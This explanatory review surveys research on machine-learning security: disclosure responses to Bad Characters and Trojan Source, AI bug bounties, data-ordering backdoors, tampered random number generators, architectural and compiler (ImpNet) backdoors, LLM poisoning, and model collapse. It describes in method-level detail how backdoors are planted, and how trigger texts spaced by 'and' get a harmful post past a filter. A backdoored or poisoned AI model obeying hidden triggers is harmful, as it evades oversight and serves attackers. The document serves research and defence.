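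Slow repairs are also common in ordinary security. In *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us*, van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij (2023) reported an email flaw to public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, which the law requires to respond. Even where the organisation had a disclosure policy, half of the reports had received no answer and led to no fix after 90 days. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined 129 organisations, 40 of which were covered by private reports. Eight months later, about half of the serious flaws were gone, but those that had received a report had done no better than the rest. The organisations in these studies mostly use software rather than make it, so they are only a rough guide to how software makers respond, but the results show that private warnings often achieve little in ordinary security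 too.

### Possible reasons for the difference

One partial explanation for the inaction is that nobody has agreed what it means to patch a model. A programmer can change a few lines of a compiler, but retraining a large model takes time and money. However, cleaning the input, as the group had proposed, requires no retraining, and Google had managed to deal even with homoglyphs.

The different habits of software developers and data scientists may matter more than the technical difficulty. Boucher points out that people who build operating systems expect to ship patches quickly, while data scientists have a different culture. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) predicted a conflict between the usual security practice of telling the supplier first and the sudden publication of a machine learning flaw that affects a widely used product. The standard process for recording vulnerabilities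 had also barely been used for models. By early 2024, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), MITRE recognised only two CVE entries for machine learning systems. When Skylight Cyber found a way to defeat Cylance's malware detector, CERT published a note about it, but the flaw got no CVE number.

Boucher suggests another explanation, that a company's security and language teams may each expect the other to fix the fault. However, responsibility for Trojan Source was also unclear. None of the suppliers that could issue CVE numbers did so, and the researchers had to get them from MITRE, which assigned them to the Unicode standard. The Unicode Consortium, which publishes the standard, objected. NVD's *CVE-2021-42574*, the entry in the American government's vulnerability database, marks the flaw as disputed and gives the Consortium's view that it arises from the nature of international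 text and that applications can mitigate it.

It seems to have helped that several parties could each fix Trojan Source independently. GitHub could protect people reading Java code whether or not Oracle agreed. A customer of a translation service can likewise clean text before sending it, but someone who relies on a social network's abuse filter has to wait for the network to act.

Incentives probably affected the responses too. A CVE number noticeably increased suppliers' attention to Trojan Source, even though MITRE issues one without judging whether the flaw is real. The bounties, the publication date and the press coverage added pressure. The AI suppliers faced less pressure, and much of the harm from a weak filter falls on people other than the supplier, such as the targets of hate speech. This explanation fits the evidence well, but the group didn't test it, for example by setting a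 deadline for only some suppliers.

Suppliers may also have thought Trojan Source was more serious. Ubuntu's *CVE-2021-42574* (2021) gives it a severity score of 8.3, or "High", and a single successful attack could spread through every product that contains the altered code. But the attacker must first get someone to accept or copy that code, whereas anybody can post a disguised insult. *Bad Characters* has no comparable score, so lower severity can't be ruled out as part of the explanation.

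### AI companies' policies in 2025 and 2026

The largest AI companies now give researchers clearer ways to report flaws in models, but much of the industry still doesn't. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind and only 18% mentioned AI risks. They cite the slow response to *Bad Characters* as one motive for the study.

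The researchers sorted the companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" ones, typically makers of models, explained which AI reports they wanted. Another 115 accepted reports but didn't mention AI. The remaining 103 rejected AI reports or, far more often, had no reporting channel. Companies whose policies addressed AI accepted reports of adversarial examples, the category that includes *Bad Characters*, 80% of the time, but accepted reports of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules, only 27% of the time. These figures describe what companies invite people to report, and a company with a good policy may still be slow to fix a flaw.

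In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as ordinary security flaws. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty for AI abuse risks*, reports can move between the safety and security teams depending on which team owns the issue. This addresses the ownership problem that Boucher described, at least within OpenAI.

OpenAI's programme favours flaws with a clear remedy. SecurityWeek reports that it pays up to $7,500 for severe, reproducible problems when the report recommends a fix. For problems outside its listed categories, OpenAI may pay if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language. A web page whose invisible instructions make an agent leak private data would probably qualify, since the programme covers agents, but a mistranslated sentence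 would be less likely to.

Rewards for ordinary security flaws are much higher. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the maximum to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). But it also runs a private programme that offers $50,000, up from $25,000, for a universal jailbreak that defeats its test of biological safeguards. The company will evidently pay for a flaw with no simple patch if it is worried enough about the possible harm.

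AI has made it harder for suppliers to deal with security reports of any kind. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* describes software maintainers swamped by AI-written reports, and sorting them may delay patches. Several bounty programmes have either shut down or banned AI-written reports. Reviewers were quick to dismiss Trojan Source in 2021, and an unfamiliar flaw like it could now be even easier to overlook.

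## How can a model be corrupted without changing its training data?

In April 2021, two months before the discovery of Trojan Source, the group published *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*. In it, Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker can corrupt a model by choosing the order in which unaltered training data reach it. Unlike Trojan Source, which involves an altered file that the programmer can view, this attack changes no files, so a developer could check every picture and label in the collection and find nothing wrong. Members of the group later attacked random number generators, network designs and compilers, which developers also tend to trust without checking.

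### Why order matters

The smallest example has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0, and two training points, at 0 and 1. With a step size of 0.5, each point moves θ halfway towards itself. If the point at 0 comes first, θ stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5. If the point at 1 comes first, θ moves to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. The same data therefore produce different values of θ depending on their order.

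The same thing happens in a network with millions of parameters. One epoch of SGD takes the parameters approximately to

θₙ₊₁ ≈ θ₁ − η Σ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σ ∇²Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lₖ(θ₁)

The first sum adds the gradients of all n batches, so its total is the same in any order. The second sum, which is the second-order term, depends on the order because it covers only the pairs in which batch k comes before batch j. ∇²Lⱼ describes how the gradient of batch j changes as the parameters move, so each product measures how much an earlier step has shifted the effect of a later one. In the example with two points, the first sum moves θ by 0.5 either way. The second adds 0.25 times the starting gradient of whichever point came first, which is 0 for the point at 0 and −1 for the point at 1. The results are again 0.5 and 0.25.

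With a small learning rate, the order of any one pair of batches makes very little difference. But an epoch of 500 steps contains 124,750 pairs, and an attacker can look for an order in which their effects add up in a harmful direction.

Shumailov and colleagues worked out when this is bound to succeed in a simplified case, with one parameter, normally distributed gradients and batches sorted from the largest gradient to the smallest. The condition is

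σ/μ ≥ √π (M/m − 1)

where μ is the average gradient, σ the spread of the gradients, and M and m the upper and lower limits of the curvature ∇²L. The attacker therefore benefits when gradients differ a lot from one another. Single examples differ more than batches do, because a batch averages over many examples. An attacker who can sort single examples should do more damage than one who can only rearrange whole batches, and the experiments confirmed this.

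The team also tried the attack on a model that fits a straight line and has only two parameters, the slope and the intercept. The data came from y = 2x + 17 plus some noise. When the points arrived one at a time, sorted by error, the parameters swung around the right values without settling. Larger training steps widened the swings, and larger batches damped them. The weakness therefore lies in the training method and doesn't require a complicated network.

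### Reordering and reshuffling

The black-box attacker can't see the target model, so the attack code trains a small model, called a surrogate, on the same batches. During the first epoch it records the data and passes it on unchanged. It then ranks the data by the surrogate's loss and delivers it from low to high, from high to low, or alternating between the two. The loss takes less computation than the gradient and can substitute for it, since examples that a model gets badly wrong usually have large gradients.

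Reordering changes the sequence of batches but not their contents. Reshuffling sorts the individual examples and splits the sorted list into new batches, so that some contain only easy examples and others only hard ones. Replacing lets examples appear repeatedly or not at all.

The table gives test accuracy for batches of 32, with the range across the sorting rules. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and AG News contains news stories labelled by topic.

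| Data and model | No attack | Reordering | Reshuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AG News, small text classifier | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

The figures for reshuffling understate the damage to the image models. They come from each model's best epoch, which was the first, when the attacker was still only collecting data. In almost all later epochs the image models did no better than guessing.

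The figures for reordering need more caution because most of the harm seems to have come from repeating the same batches, not from their sequence. In the main experiment, the attacker reused the first epoch's batches throughout, including the random cropping and rotation that developers normally vary to stop a model from memorising its training pictures. The attacked ResNet-18 scored over 99% on its training pictures but below 80% on new ones, which is typical of memorisation. When the attacker instead collected fresh batches in every epoch, reordering lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. Even with fresh batches, reshuffling reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to between 11% and 35%.

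An attacker who wants only to delay training needs much less time. In another experiment, Shumailov and colleagues interfered only in the tenth epoch. The most damaging version, in which every batch contained pictures of one class, undid most of what the model had learned, and the damage lasted more than 90 epochs. A milder attack, which reordered whole batches from low to high loss, still left the model 3% less accurate at epoch 100. A company that rents its computers by the hour pays for such delays, so for it this is an attack on availability, like a sponge example.

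### Backdoors from clean data

Genuine data can also plant a backdoor. SGD combines the gradients of all the examples in a batch into one update, so two batches with different contents but nearly the same gradient change the model in nearly the same way. The attacker uses this to imitate poisoned data:

1. The attacker adds the trigger to some training pictures and gives them the label that the backdoor should produce. The target model never receives these pictures.
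2. The attack code computes the gradient that they would cause. In a black-box attack it uses the surrogate for this.
3. It draws 300 random selections of genuine pictures and compares their gradients with the poisoned one.
4. It sends the closest match to the target model as part of the next batch.

The attacker looks for genuine data X whose loss gradient is as close as possible to that of a poisoned batch X̂, minimising ‖∇L(X̂) − ∇L(X)‖². Up to 30% of each batch consists of ordinary random examples, so the model keeps learning its normal task.

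The imitation can succeed only if the genuine gradients vary in enough directions. For instance, if every available gradient had the form (x, 2x), no combination could produce (1, 1). A larger dataset gives the attacker more gradients to choose from, so it should make the method more effective.

The team tested two triggers on a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10. One was a set of nine white lines across the top of a picture, and the other was a flag-like pattern over all of it. The table shows how often a picture with the trigger received the attacker's label, for batches of 32.

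| Training | Attacker's label |
|---|---|
| No attack | 11% |
| Pictures with the trigger added to the training data | 99.7% |
| Genuine data only, flag, white-box | 91% |
| Genuine data only, flag, black-box | 56% |
| Genuine data only, white lines, white-box | 34% |
| Genuine data only, white lines, black-box | 18% |

Accuracy on normal pictures stayed at about 80%. Most models learned the backdoor after three to five of the chosen batches. The success rate varied widely with the attacker's target label, by about 20 percentage points either way for the black-box flag. Both triggers altered the picture by an amount the paper gives as 30% of the image, so they are much more conspicuous than the single red pixel in the tank example.

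It was easier to make the model mislabel one particular picture. It took three to five batches for two of the four networks tested, about ten for MobileNet and about fifty for VGG-16. None of the networks lost more than 10% of its accuracy.

These backdoors depend on replacing, because the attacker picks some genuine pictures more often than others, so the attack changes more than the order of the data. A developer who counted how often each picture had reached the model might notice it, but the same count would not reveal reordering or reshuffling.

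### Ten rich men and ten poor women

Light Blue Touchpaper illustrates the work with a hypothetical company that wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring system. The company collects financial data that fairly represent the whole population, but starts the training with ten rich men and ten poor women from that set. These first examples bias the model, yet the company can truthfully say that its data were fair. Anderson presents this on his home page as something an attacker can do.

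The paper does not test the story of the twenty people. Its experiments use photographs and news articles, and Shumailov and colleagues leave the implications for fairness to future work. The story is best read as an illustration of the threat, and there is some reason to doubt its details. In the example with two points, the last point influences the result twice as much as the first, because each later step partly overwrites the earlier ones. Twenty people at the very beginning of a long training run may therefore have little effect on the final model.

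In the closest test, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues in Singapore trained small networks on tasks that included predicting people's income, and compared the errors for women and men (*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, 2023). Across fifty training runs, the gap in errors varied considerably, although overall accuracy hardly changed. Nearly all of this variation came from the order of the data. Fairness rose and fell together in runs with the same order but different starting parameters, with a correlation of about 0.94. The predictions for under-represented groups were the least stable.

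Ganesh and colleagues then ordered the training data to widen or narrow the gap on purpose. A single epoch was enough, with little effect on overall accuracy, and the attack worked even when the developer used a method meant to reduce bias. So Anderson was right that order alone can make a model sexist. But the most recent data had the greatest influence, whatever came before, so examples of rich men and poor women would bias the model most if they came at the end.

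The company might be able to bias the model without tampering with the order of the training data. Fairness varies so much between random orders that the company could train the model fifty times and release the most biased version, and every run would pass a test for randomness.

### Tampering with the source of noise

Data ordering works because developers assume that a supposedly random process really is random. Machine learning relies on the same assumption elsewhere, including in a popular defence against adversarial examples called randomised smoothing. To classify a picture, the system makes thousands of copies, adds different random noise to each, runs them all through the network and takes a vote. If one label wins clearly, a theorem says that no change below a certain size can alter the result of the vote. This size is the certified radius:

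R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ the winner's share of the vote and p₂ the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal distribution's bell curve. If σ is 0.25 and the winner beats a single rival by 84% to 16%, the radius is about 0.25. At 98% to 2%, it is about 0.5. Because the system estimates the shares from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, usually set at 0.1%.

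The theorem assumes that the noise is normally distributed. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, asked what happens if an attacker controls the noise. In their example, an analyst looking for enemy tanks in satellite images uses randomised smoothing to guard against camouflage. If the certified radius is too large, the analyst trusts a prediction that an enemy could easily have manipulated. If it is too small, the analyst may ignore a real tank or waste time on more computation.

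They first replaced the normal distribution with cruder ones. This distorted the certificates, but some of the substitutions were easy to notice. With uniform noise, for example, the number of correct answers on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 374 to 140.

They then hid the attack inside PCG64, the default random number generator of NumPy, a widely used software library. PCG64 produces 64-bit numbers. To turn one into normally distributed noise, NumPy uses eight bits to pick a slice of the bell curve, one to choose the sign, and the other 55 to pick a position within the slice. Dahiya and colleagues tried altering each part. The most effective change turned minus signs into plus signs, either always or occasionally. The second moved values to slices nearer the centre. The third skewed the positions within the slices and had little effect. None of them changed the classifier's accuracy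 enough to attract attention.

Removing every minus sign increased the certified radius of one photograph to 81 times its proper size, the figure given in the paper's abstract. Most photographs were much less affected. Among those whose label stayed the same, 28% received a radius at least 1.5 times its proper size, while 24% received a smaller one. In the subtlest version, which changed only some of the signs, 9% had a radius at least 1.5 times its proper size, and the largest increase was 18-fold. Even a 1.5-fold increase is dangerous. In an earlier study on larger photographs, adversarial examples turned up within 1.5 times the true radius 17% of the time and within twice the radius 53% of the time.

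### Why the standard tests missed it

NIST publishes fifteen statistical tests for random bit generators. Dahiya and colleagues say that these tests, with default settings, fail to detect the attack, but their detailed results show that detection depends on sample size. Three of the tests detected every version of the attack in samples of a million bits. They missed the subtlest versions only in samples smaller than about 100,000 bits, but NIST's recommended minimum for these three tests is 100 bits.

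Bias is easier to detect in a larger sample. The simplest of the three tests counts ones and zeros, which should be about equally common. If one bit in every 64 is always zero, the share of ones drops from 50% to about 49.2%. In a sample of 100 bits, that lowers the expected number of ones by less than one, while chance typically changes the count by about five. In a million bits, it lowers the expected number by about 7,800, while chance typically changes the count by about 500.

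NIST designed the tests for cryptography, which mainly requires that nobody can predict the next bit. Randomised smoothing needs noise with the right shape, and an unpredictable generator could still produce the wrong one. Dahiya and colleagues therefore recommend testing the noise itself on around 100,000 samples, using several tests because none of the shape tests they tried caught every attack. One well-regarded test, applied to 5,000 samples, missed the mildest version of the attack that moves values towards the centre.

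Developers can run such tests before a system goes into service, but not continuously, because NIST's suite takes hours to run and machine learning uses random numbers at a much higher rate than cryptography does. That rate also makes it hard to copy cryptographers who distrust a computer's random numbers and process them further before use.

### Backdoors in a network's design

A user who downloads a model might discard its parameters and retrain it from random ones. This removes any backdoor in the parameters, but the user normally keeps the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections). In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) hid a backdoor in the architecture itself. Anderson was not involved, but four of his regular collaborators were.

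They added a connection that carries the original image past most of the network to one of its later layers. On the way, a fixed formula checks each 3×3 block of pixels for a black and white chequerboard:

A = average(e^(β·image) − δ)^α × average(e^(−β·image) − δ)^α

The first factor is large where there are white pixels and the second where there are black ones, so the product is large only where both occur together. The high power α makes the difference extreme. The paper's first version of the formula, which detected only white, gave about 224 for a white pixel and 0 for a mid-grey one. The extra connection adds almost nothing on a normal image, but when the chequerboard is present it adds a number large enough to outweigh everything else the later layers receive.

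The formula has no trainable parameters, so training can't change it. But if it reacts by accident to ordinary pictures, the rest of the network learns to compensate during training. This happened with the first version, which reacted to any white patch, so the team switched to a chequerboard.

The new version worked well on CIFAR-10. The attacked network classified 80.2% of normal pictures correctly, compared with 81.4% for a clean network. When the pictures had a small chequerboard in the corner, its accuracy fell to 10.0%, no better than guessing. Two older attacks, one using poisoned data and the other edited parameters, did similar damage at this stage.

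The three kinds of backdoor behaved differently once the victim trained the model further. In one test, the victim adapted a German traffic-sign network to Belgian signs. The backdoor from edited parameters disappeared within one epoch and the one from poisoned data faded gradually, but the architectural backdoor remained. In another test, the victim discarded all the parameters and trained the network from scratch to recognise twelve celebrities. Only the architectural backdoor survived, reducing accuracy about eightfold. In the paper's examples, the network identified everybody with a chequerboard in the picture as Will Smith.

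The attacker could not have chosen Will Smith in advance. They design the backdoor without knowing what parameters the network will learn, so they can cause a wrong answer but can't choose which one. Someone who looks at the network's design can find the backdoor fairly easily, because it needs a path from the input to the later layers that bypasses everything trainable. But few users look, and some modern networks come from automated searches that produce tangled designs, where an extra connection would be hard to notice.

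Other researchers have since extended the idea. Online services often process several users' requests together in one batch, and according to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), such a backdoor can also leak one user's results to another or alter them. It can therefore compromise confidentiality as well as integrity.

### Backdoors in the compiler

Before a network runs on a phone or in a car, a compiler usually translates it into instructions for that device's processor. In 1984 Ken Thompson showed that a malicious compiler can plant a backdoor in a program whose source code has none. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to neural networks in *ImpNet*. They modified TVM, a popular machine learning compiler, so that it adds a small detector to every network it compiles. When the detector finds the attacker's trigger in an input, it replaces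 the network's answer with one the attacker chose.

The trigger is a pattern of repetition. In a text, it can be the distances between successive uses of the word "and". An attacker with a little literary skill can write a natural paragraph that has the right distances. In one example, a filter flagged a text about blowing up buses as harmful, but passed another version with the "and"s in the right places. The attacker can also insert blank braille characters, which look like spaces, without changing the words, much as in *Bad Characters*. In a picture, the trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in which some colour values differ by one step of brightness.

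Nobody is likely to find such a trigger by chance or trial and error. Seven "and"s up to nine words apart can form 9⁷ patterns, about 4.8 million, and the chosen one did not occur in Wikipedia. The picture trigger has 2³⁰⁰ possibilities. Clifford and colleagues report that ImpNet worked every time and did not affect accuracy on normal inputs. They put the average success rate of earlier backdoors from data ordering at 45%.

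The usual inspections of a model's data, parameters and architecture can't find the backdoor, because it isn't in any of them. In one compiled language model, ImpNet added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function. Someone who knew what to look for could find them, but an attacker can remove the names that give them away. One possible defence is to run the model a second time with slight noise added to the input, which destroys the trigger, and compare the answers. This doubles the computation, and a sturdier trigger might survive the noise.

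The table shows what honest retraining does to each kind of attack, and where a defender would have to look.

| Attack | Enters through | After honest retraining | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | The training set | Gone, if the new data are clean | The data |
| Data ordering | The system that delivers the data | Gone, if the new order is random | A log of the batches |
| Tampered noise | The random number generator | Still there, outside the model | Large samples of the noise |
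| Architectural backdoor | The network's design | Still there, if the design is the same | Connections around the trainable layers |
| ImpNet | The compiler | Back after the next compilation | The compiler's source code |

### Does the attacker need too much access?

Each of these attackers must control something that the developer relies on. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their data-ordering attack assumes one of the strongest threat models in the literature. Somebody who can run code on a company's storage system during training could probably also steal the data, change the labels or replace the finished model, none of which requires a surrogate model. The main advantage of a data-ordering attack is that it is hard to detect afterwards, because the data are intact.

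Researchers usually argue that few developers control their whole system. In his slides, Anderson points out that the data for a large model often belong to different departments or firms, and travel to the data centre through outside delivery networks. He wanted alarms at every stage. Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that programmers constantly copy network designs from the internet. Even standard designs such as LeNet5 and ResNet circulate in several slightly different versions, and the differences affect accuracy. Clifford and colleagues cite a case in which an attacker inserted a malicious component into PyTorch, a machine learning framework downloaded 15 million times in a month.

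There is also a precedent for weakening random number generators. In the 2000s the NSA, an American intelligence agency, pushed NIST to include a generator called Dual EC in a standard. Cryptographers had doubts about it by 2005, but the security company RSA still made it the default in one of its products. Dahiya and colleagues say that documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 confirmed that the NSA had a programme to weaken encryption standards in this way.

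The reply is most convincing for designs and compilers, where an attacker can publish something useful and wait for others to adopt it. It is less convincing for data ordering, because the attack code has to stay in place for at least one epoch and train a second model without anyone noticing the extra computation. A cloud company or a state agency could manage that, but an ordinary criminal would probably choose an easier method.

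### Poisoning large language models

An easier way to corrupt a large language model is to publish poisoned text on the public web, where anyone can post and where developers collect much of their training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the data, an impractical number of pages for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage hardly affects whether an attack succeeds.

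The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase. At every model size, 250 such documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The experiment did not test models as large as today's leading ones, and gibberish is a fairly harmless result. But the number of documents was also the deciding factor when the researchers trained a finished chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

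Souly and colleagues also varied how many poisoned examples each batch contained and how often such batches appeared, using a published model with 6.9 billion parameters. The total number of poisoned examples mattered far more than either, but the model needed more of them in total when many were packed into the same batch. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been arranged, but they tried too few arrangements to say how.

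These results suggest that an attacker who can edit web pages has little need to manipulate data ordering. Reordering would suit an insider at a company that screens its data carefully, since a screening program could find the 250 documents. Such documents may be hard to find, though. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor that reacts to the emotional style of a text, so a filter that searches for strange phrases would have little to detect. The attacker in that study supplies a small part of the data a company uses to adapt a model, and has no access to the training system.

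### Provenance

Clifford and colleagues conclude that the defender needs provenance, a trustworthy record of where every part of a model, from the data to the hardware, came from and what happened to it. They advise users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can check. They also say compiler teams should examine every contribution, even if that means they can't support every type of chip. They accept that this could make models slower.

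A digital signature supplies part of such a record by proving that a model came from the holder of a certain key, such as a well-known company. But if that company used an infected compiler, it will have signed the backdoor too.

For data ordering, Shumailov and colleagues want developers to be able to show where the randomness behind each batch came from. This is possible in principle because a software generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. An auditor who knows the seed can recompute the order and compare it with a log of what the model received. The log has to be recorded at the model's end, because an attacker who controls the delivery of data could falsify a log made there. Someone other than the developer should also choose the seed in advance. Otherwise the company with the sexist credit-scoring system could try fifty seeds and keep the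 one that gave the result it wanted.

A scheme called proof-of-learning lets whoever trains a model prove that they did the necessary computation. It is meant to settle disputes over stolen models and to check the work of computers that train a model jointly. Clifford and colleagues point out that it wouldn't help against ImpNet, because the compiler adds the backdoor after training.

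## What did the model-collapse paper show?

Data poisoning normally requires an attacker, but in 2023 Anderson, Shumailov and four co-authors argued that language models could spoil their successors' training data without one. Language models produce a growing share of the web text that developers use for training. A new model learns partly from the output of older ones, and its own output may end up in the next model's training data. Generative models produce new text, pictures or other data resembling what they learned from. Model collapse is the degradation of successive generative models trained on the output of earlier ones, starting with the loss of rare cases.

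### From preprint to *Nature*

The authors put the first version online in May 2023 under the title *Model Dementia*. According to a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia objected to the name. The authors then chose "model collapse", after "mode collapse", a fault in which an image generator keeps producing a few similar pictures. They asked Google's chatbot Bard for a new title and picked *The Curse of Recursion* from its five suggestions.

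The writer Ted Chiang had already described the basic idea in a February 2023 essay, which compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of all the text on the internet and remarked that copies of copies get worse. According to the blog post, the authors noticed his essay only after they had published. They saw their contribution as the mathematics and the claim that the effect is universal.

*Nature* received the manuscript in October 2023, accepted it in May 2024 and published it on 24 July 2024. Anderson died in March 2024, during the review, and his co-authors dedicated the article to him. He was the only author listed at the Computer Laboratory. Shumaylov, the other author with a Cambridge address, worked in the Department of Applied Mathematics and Theoretical Physics.

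According to the paper's contribution statement, Shumailov and Shumaylov developed the idea and the mathematics, and Shumailov and Zhao ran the language-model experiments. Papernot, Gal and Anderson supervised the project, and everyone helped with the writing. The security group's direct part in the paper was therefore Anderson's supervision, though Shumailov had trained there.

The preprint was well known long before *Nature* published it. Anderson's home page lists coverage in *The Atlantic*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *New Scientist*, among others.

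### Poisoning without an attacker

*The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2023) compares generated text to an older problem in web security. Content farms employed people to write large numbers of cheap articles to attract search traffic, and troll farms did something similar on social networks. The preprint calls these farms a form of human "language models" whose job was to mislead algorithms, and treats them as an early case of long-term poisoning. Google responded by ranking farmed articles lower and giving more weight to trustworthy sources such as educational sites, while DuckDuckGo removed the articles altogether. A language model can do the farms' work automatically and therefore on a far larger scale.

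The comparison with content farms fits the effect on the data better than the motive. A content farm tries to deceive a search engine, while most people who publish generated text aren't trying to influence future models. Light Blue Touchpaper's other comparison, with plastic in the oceans and carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, is closer. The remedy differs too. A search engine could downgrade a content farm once it knew the farm's web address, but generated text appears on all kinds of sites, including reputable ones.

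The preprint also distinguishes model collapse from catastrophic forgetting, in which a single network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Model collapse involves several networks. Each may remember everything it learned, but the data it learned from were already distorted.

Shumailov and colleagues expected a "first mover advantage" for companies that had copied the web before generated text filled it. Light Blue Touchpaper also includes companies that control the places where people interact with computers, and mentions AI start-ups "hammering" the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages. For everyone else, Shumailov and colleagues proposed that developers share provenance information to help tell which text came from a model, but they left open how anyone could do this for the entire web.

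Papernot was doubtful about the alternatives. In the University of Toronto's *Training AI on machine-generated text could lead to ‘model collapse,’ researchers warn*, he said that filters for machine-written text would become harder to build as the text improved, and that competition could keep chatbot makers from jointly collecting good human writing. He thought there was enough human text for now.

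### Early and late collapse

A distribution gives the probability of everything a dataset might contain. Its tails are the improbable parts, such as rare words, unusual opinions or uncommon diseases. In early model collapse, a model begins to lose the tails. In late model collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

Early collapse can be hard to notice because rare cases have little effect on an average score. But Shumailov and colleagues point out that improbable events often concern marginalised groups, so a model that no longer represents these events may be less fair to those groups.

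The *Nature* article gives three sources of error that build up from one generation to the next:

- **Finite samples.** This is the main one. Any sample differs a little from the distribution it came from, and only an infinite sample would remove the difference. In one of the preprint's tests, the average of ten million random numbers still missed the true value by about 0.00025.
- **Limited expressiveness.** A model may be too simple for the data. Someone who fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks will get a bad fit however many data there are. On its own, this does damage only once, since a second bell curve can copy the first exactly.
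- **Imperfect training.** Even with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the learning method may settle on a distorted answer. SGD favours some solutions over others, and so does the choice of loss function.

These errors can cancel out or reinforce each other. A more flexible model may capture the tails of the distribution better, but may also fit random noise in its training sample and pass it on to later models.

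The article's supplement contains a mathematical example in which collapse happens even with unlimited data. Each generation slightly smooths its estimate of the distribution, as statisticians often do to avoid fitting noise. In effect, this multiplies every feature of the distribution by a number below 1, which is lowest for the finest details. Suppose the number is 0.9 for a broad feature and 0.5 for a fine one. After five generations, 59% of the broad feature remains but only 3% of the fine one.

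### How a rare item disappears

Each new generation can learn from a mixture of three kinds of data:

pᵢ₊₁ = α p_θ + β pᵢ + γ p₀

Here p_θ is the output of the newest model, pᵢ the data that the previous generation used and p₀ the original human data. The shares α, β and γ add up to 1. The main theory makes the harshest possible assumption by setting β and γ to zero, so that every model learns only from the output of the one before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, a later paper, objects that in reality new text is added to the old data instead of replacing it.

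The article as first printed set α and γ to zero, which would have left out the new model's output. In March 2025, *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) changed α to β. The same error appears in the earlier preprint and in the supplement. It doesn't affect the results, because the proofs use the right assumption.

The simplest case leaves finite samples as the only source of error. The model counts how often each item occurs in its data, then produces items at exactly those rates. Suppose an item has a probability of 1% and each generation learns from 100 samples. The chance that the item is missing from all of them is

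0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If that happens, the next model gives the item a probability of zero and never produces it, so no later model can learn it. If the item appears twice, its probability rises to 2%, and it is less likely to disappear in the next generation. Its average probability over many repetitions of the experiment stays at 1%. But an item can recover from a low probability and not from zero, so the chance that it has disappeared grows with each generation, reaching about 53% by the second.

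The process is a Markov chain, meaning each state depends only on the one before. Once all 100 samples are the same item, every later sample will be that item too. Shumailov and colleagues show that the chain is certain to end in such a state. The chance that a particular item is the one left equals its original probability, so the 1% item has a 99% chance of disappearing.

A word may take a very long time to disappear under recursive training. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that this time is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. A word that occurred a thousand times should therefore last about a hundred times as long as one that occurred ten times.

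The argument is harder to apply to a neural network. A language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to sentences that weren't in its data, so something lost could reappear. Shumailov and colleagues reply that computers store parameters with limited precision, so the number of possible models is finite and the same reasoning applies, provided the model can reach a state in which it always produces the same thing. In the preprint's appendix, they concede that errors in fitting might prevent this.

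### The Gaussian theorem

The article's main theorem is about Gaussian distributions, or bell curves. A bell curve's mean is its centre, and its variance measures its spread. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

Take people's heights, with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The first model measures 100 people and fits a bell curve. The second draws 100 imaginary people from that curve and fits a new curve to them, and so on. The theorem makes these assumptions:

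1. The original data are not all identical. They need not follow a bell curve.
2. Every generation fits a Gaussian, using the standard unbiased estimates of the mean and variance.
3. Every generation uses the same number of samples, all from the model before it.

As the number of generations n grows, two things then happen:

E[W₂²(N(μₙ, Σₙ), D₀)] → ∞

Σₙ → 0 with probability 1

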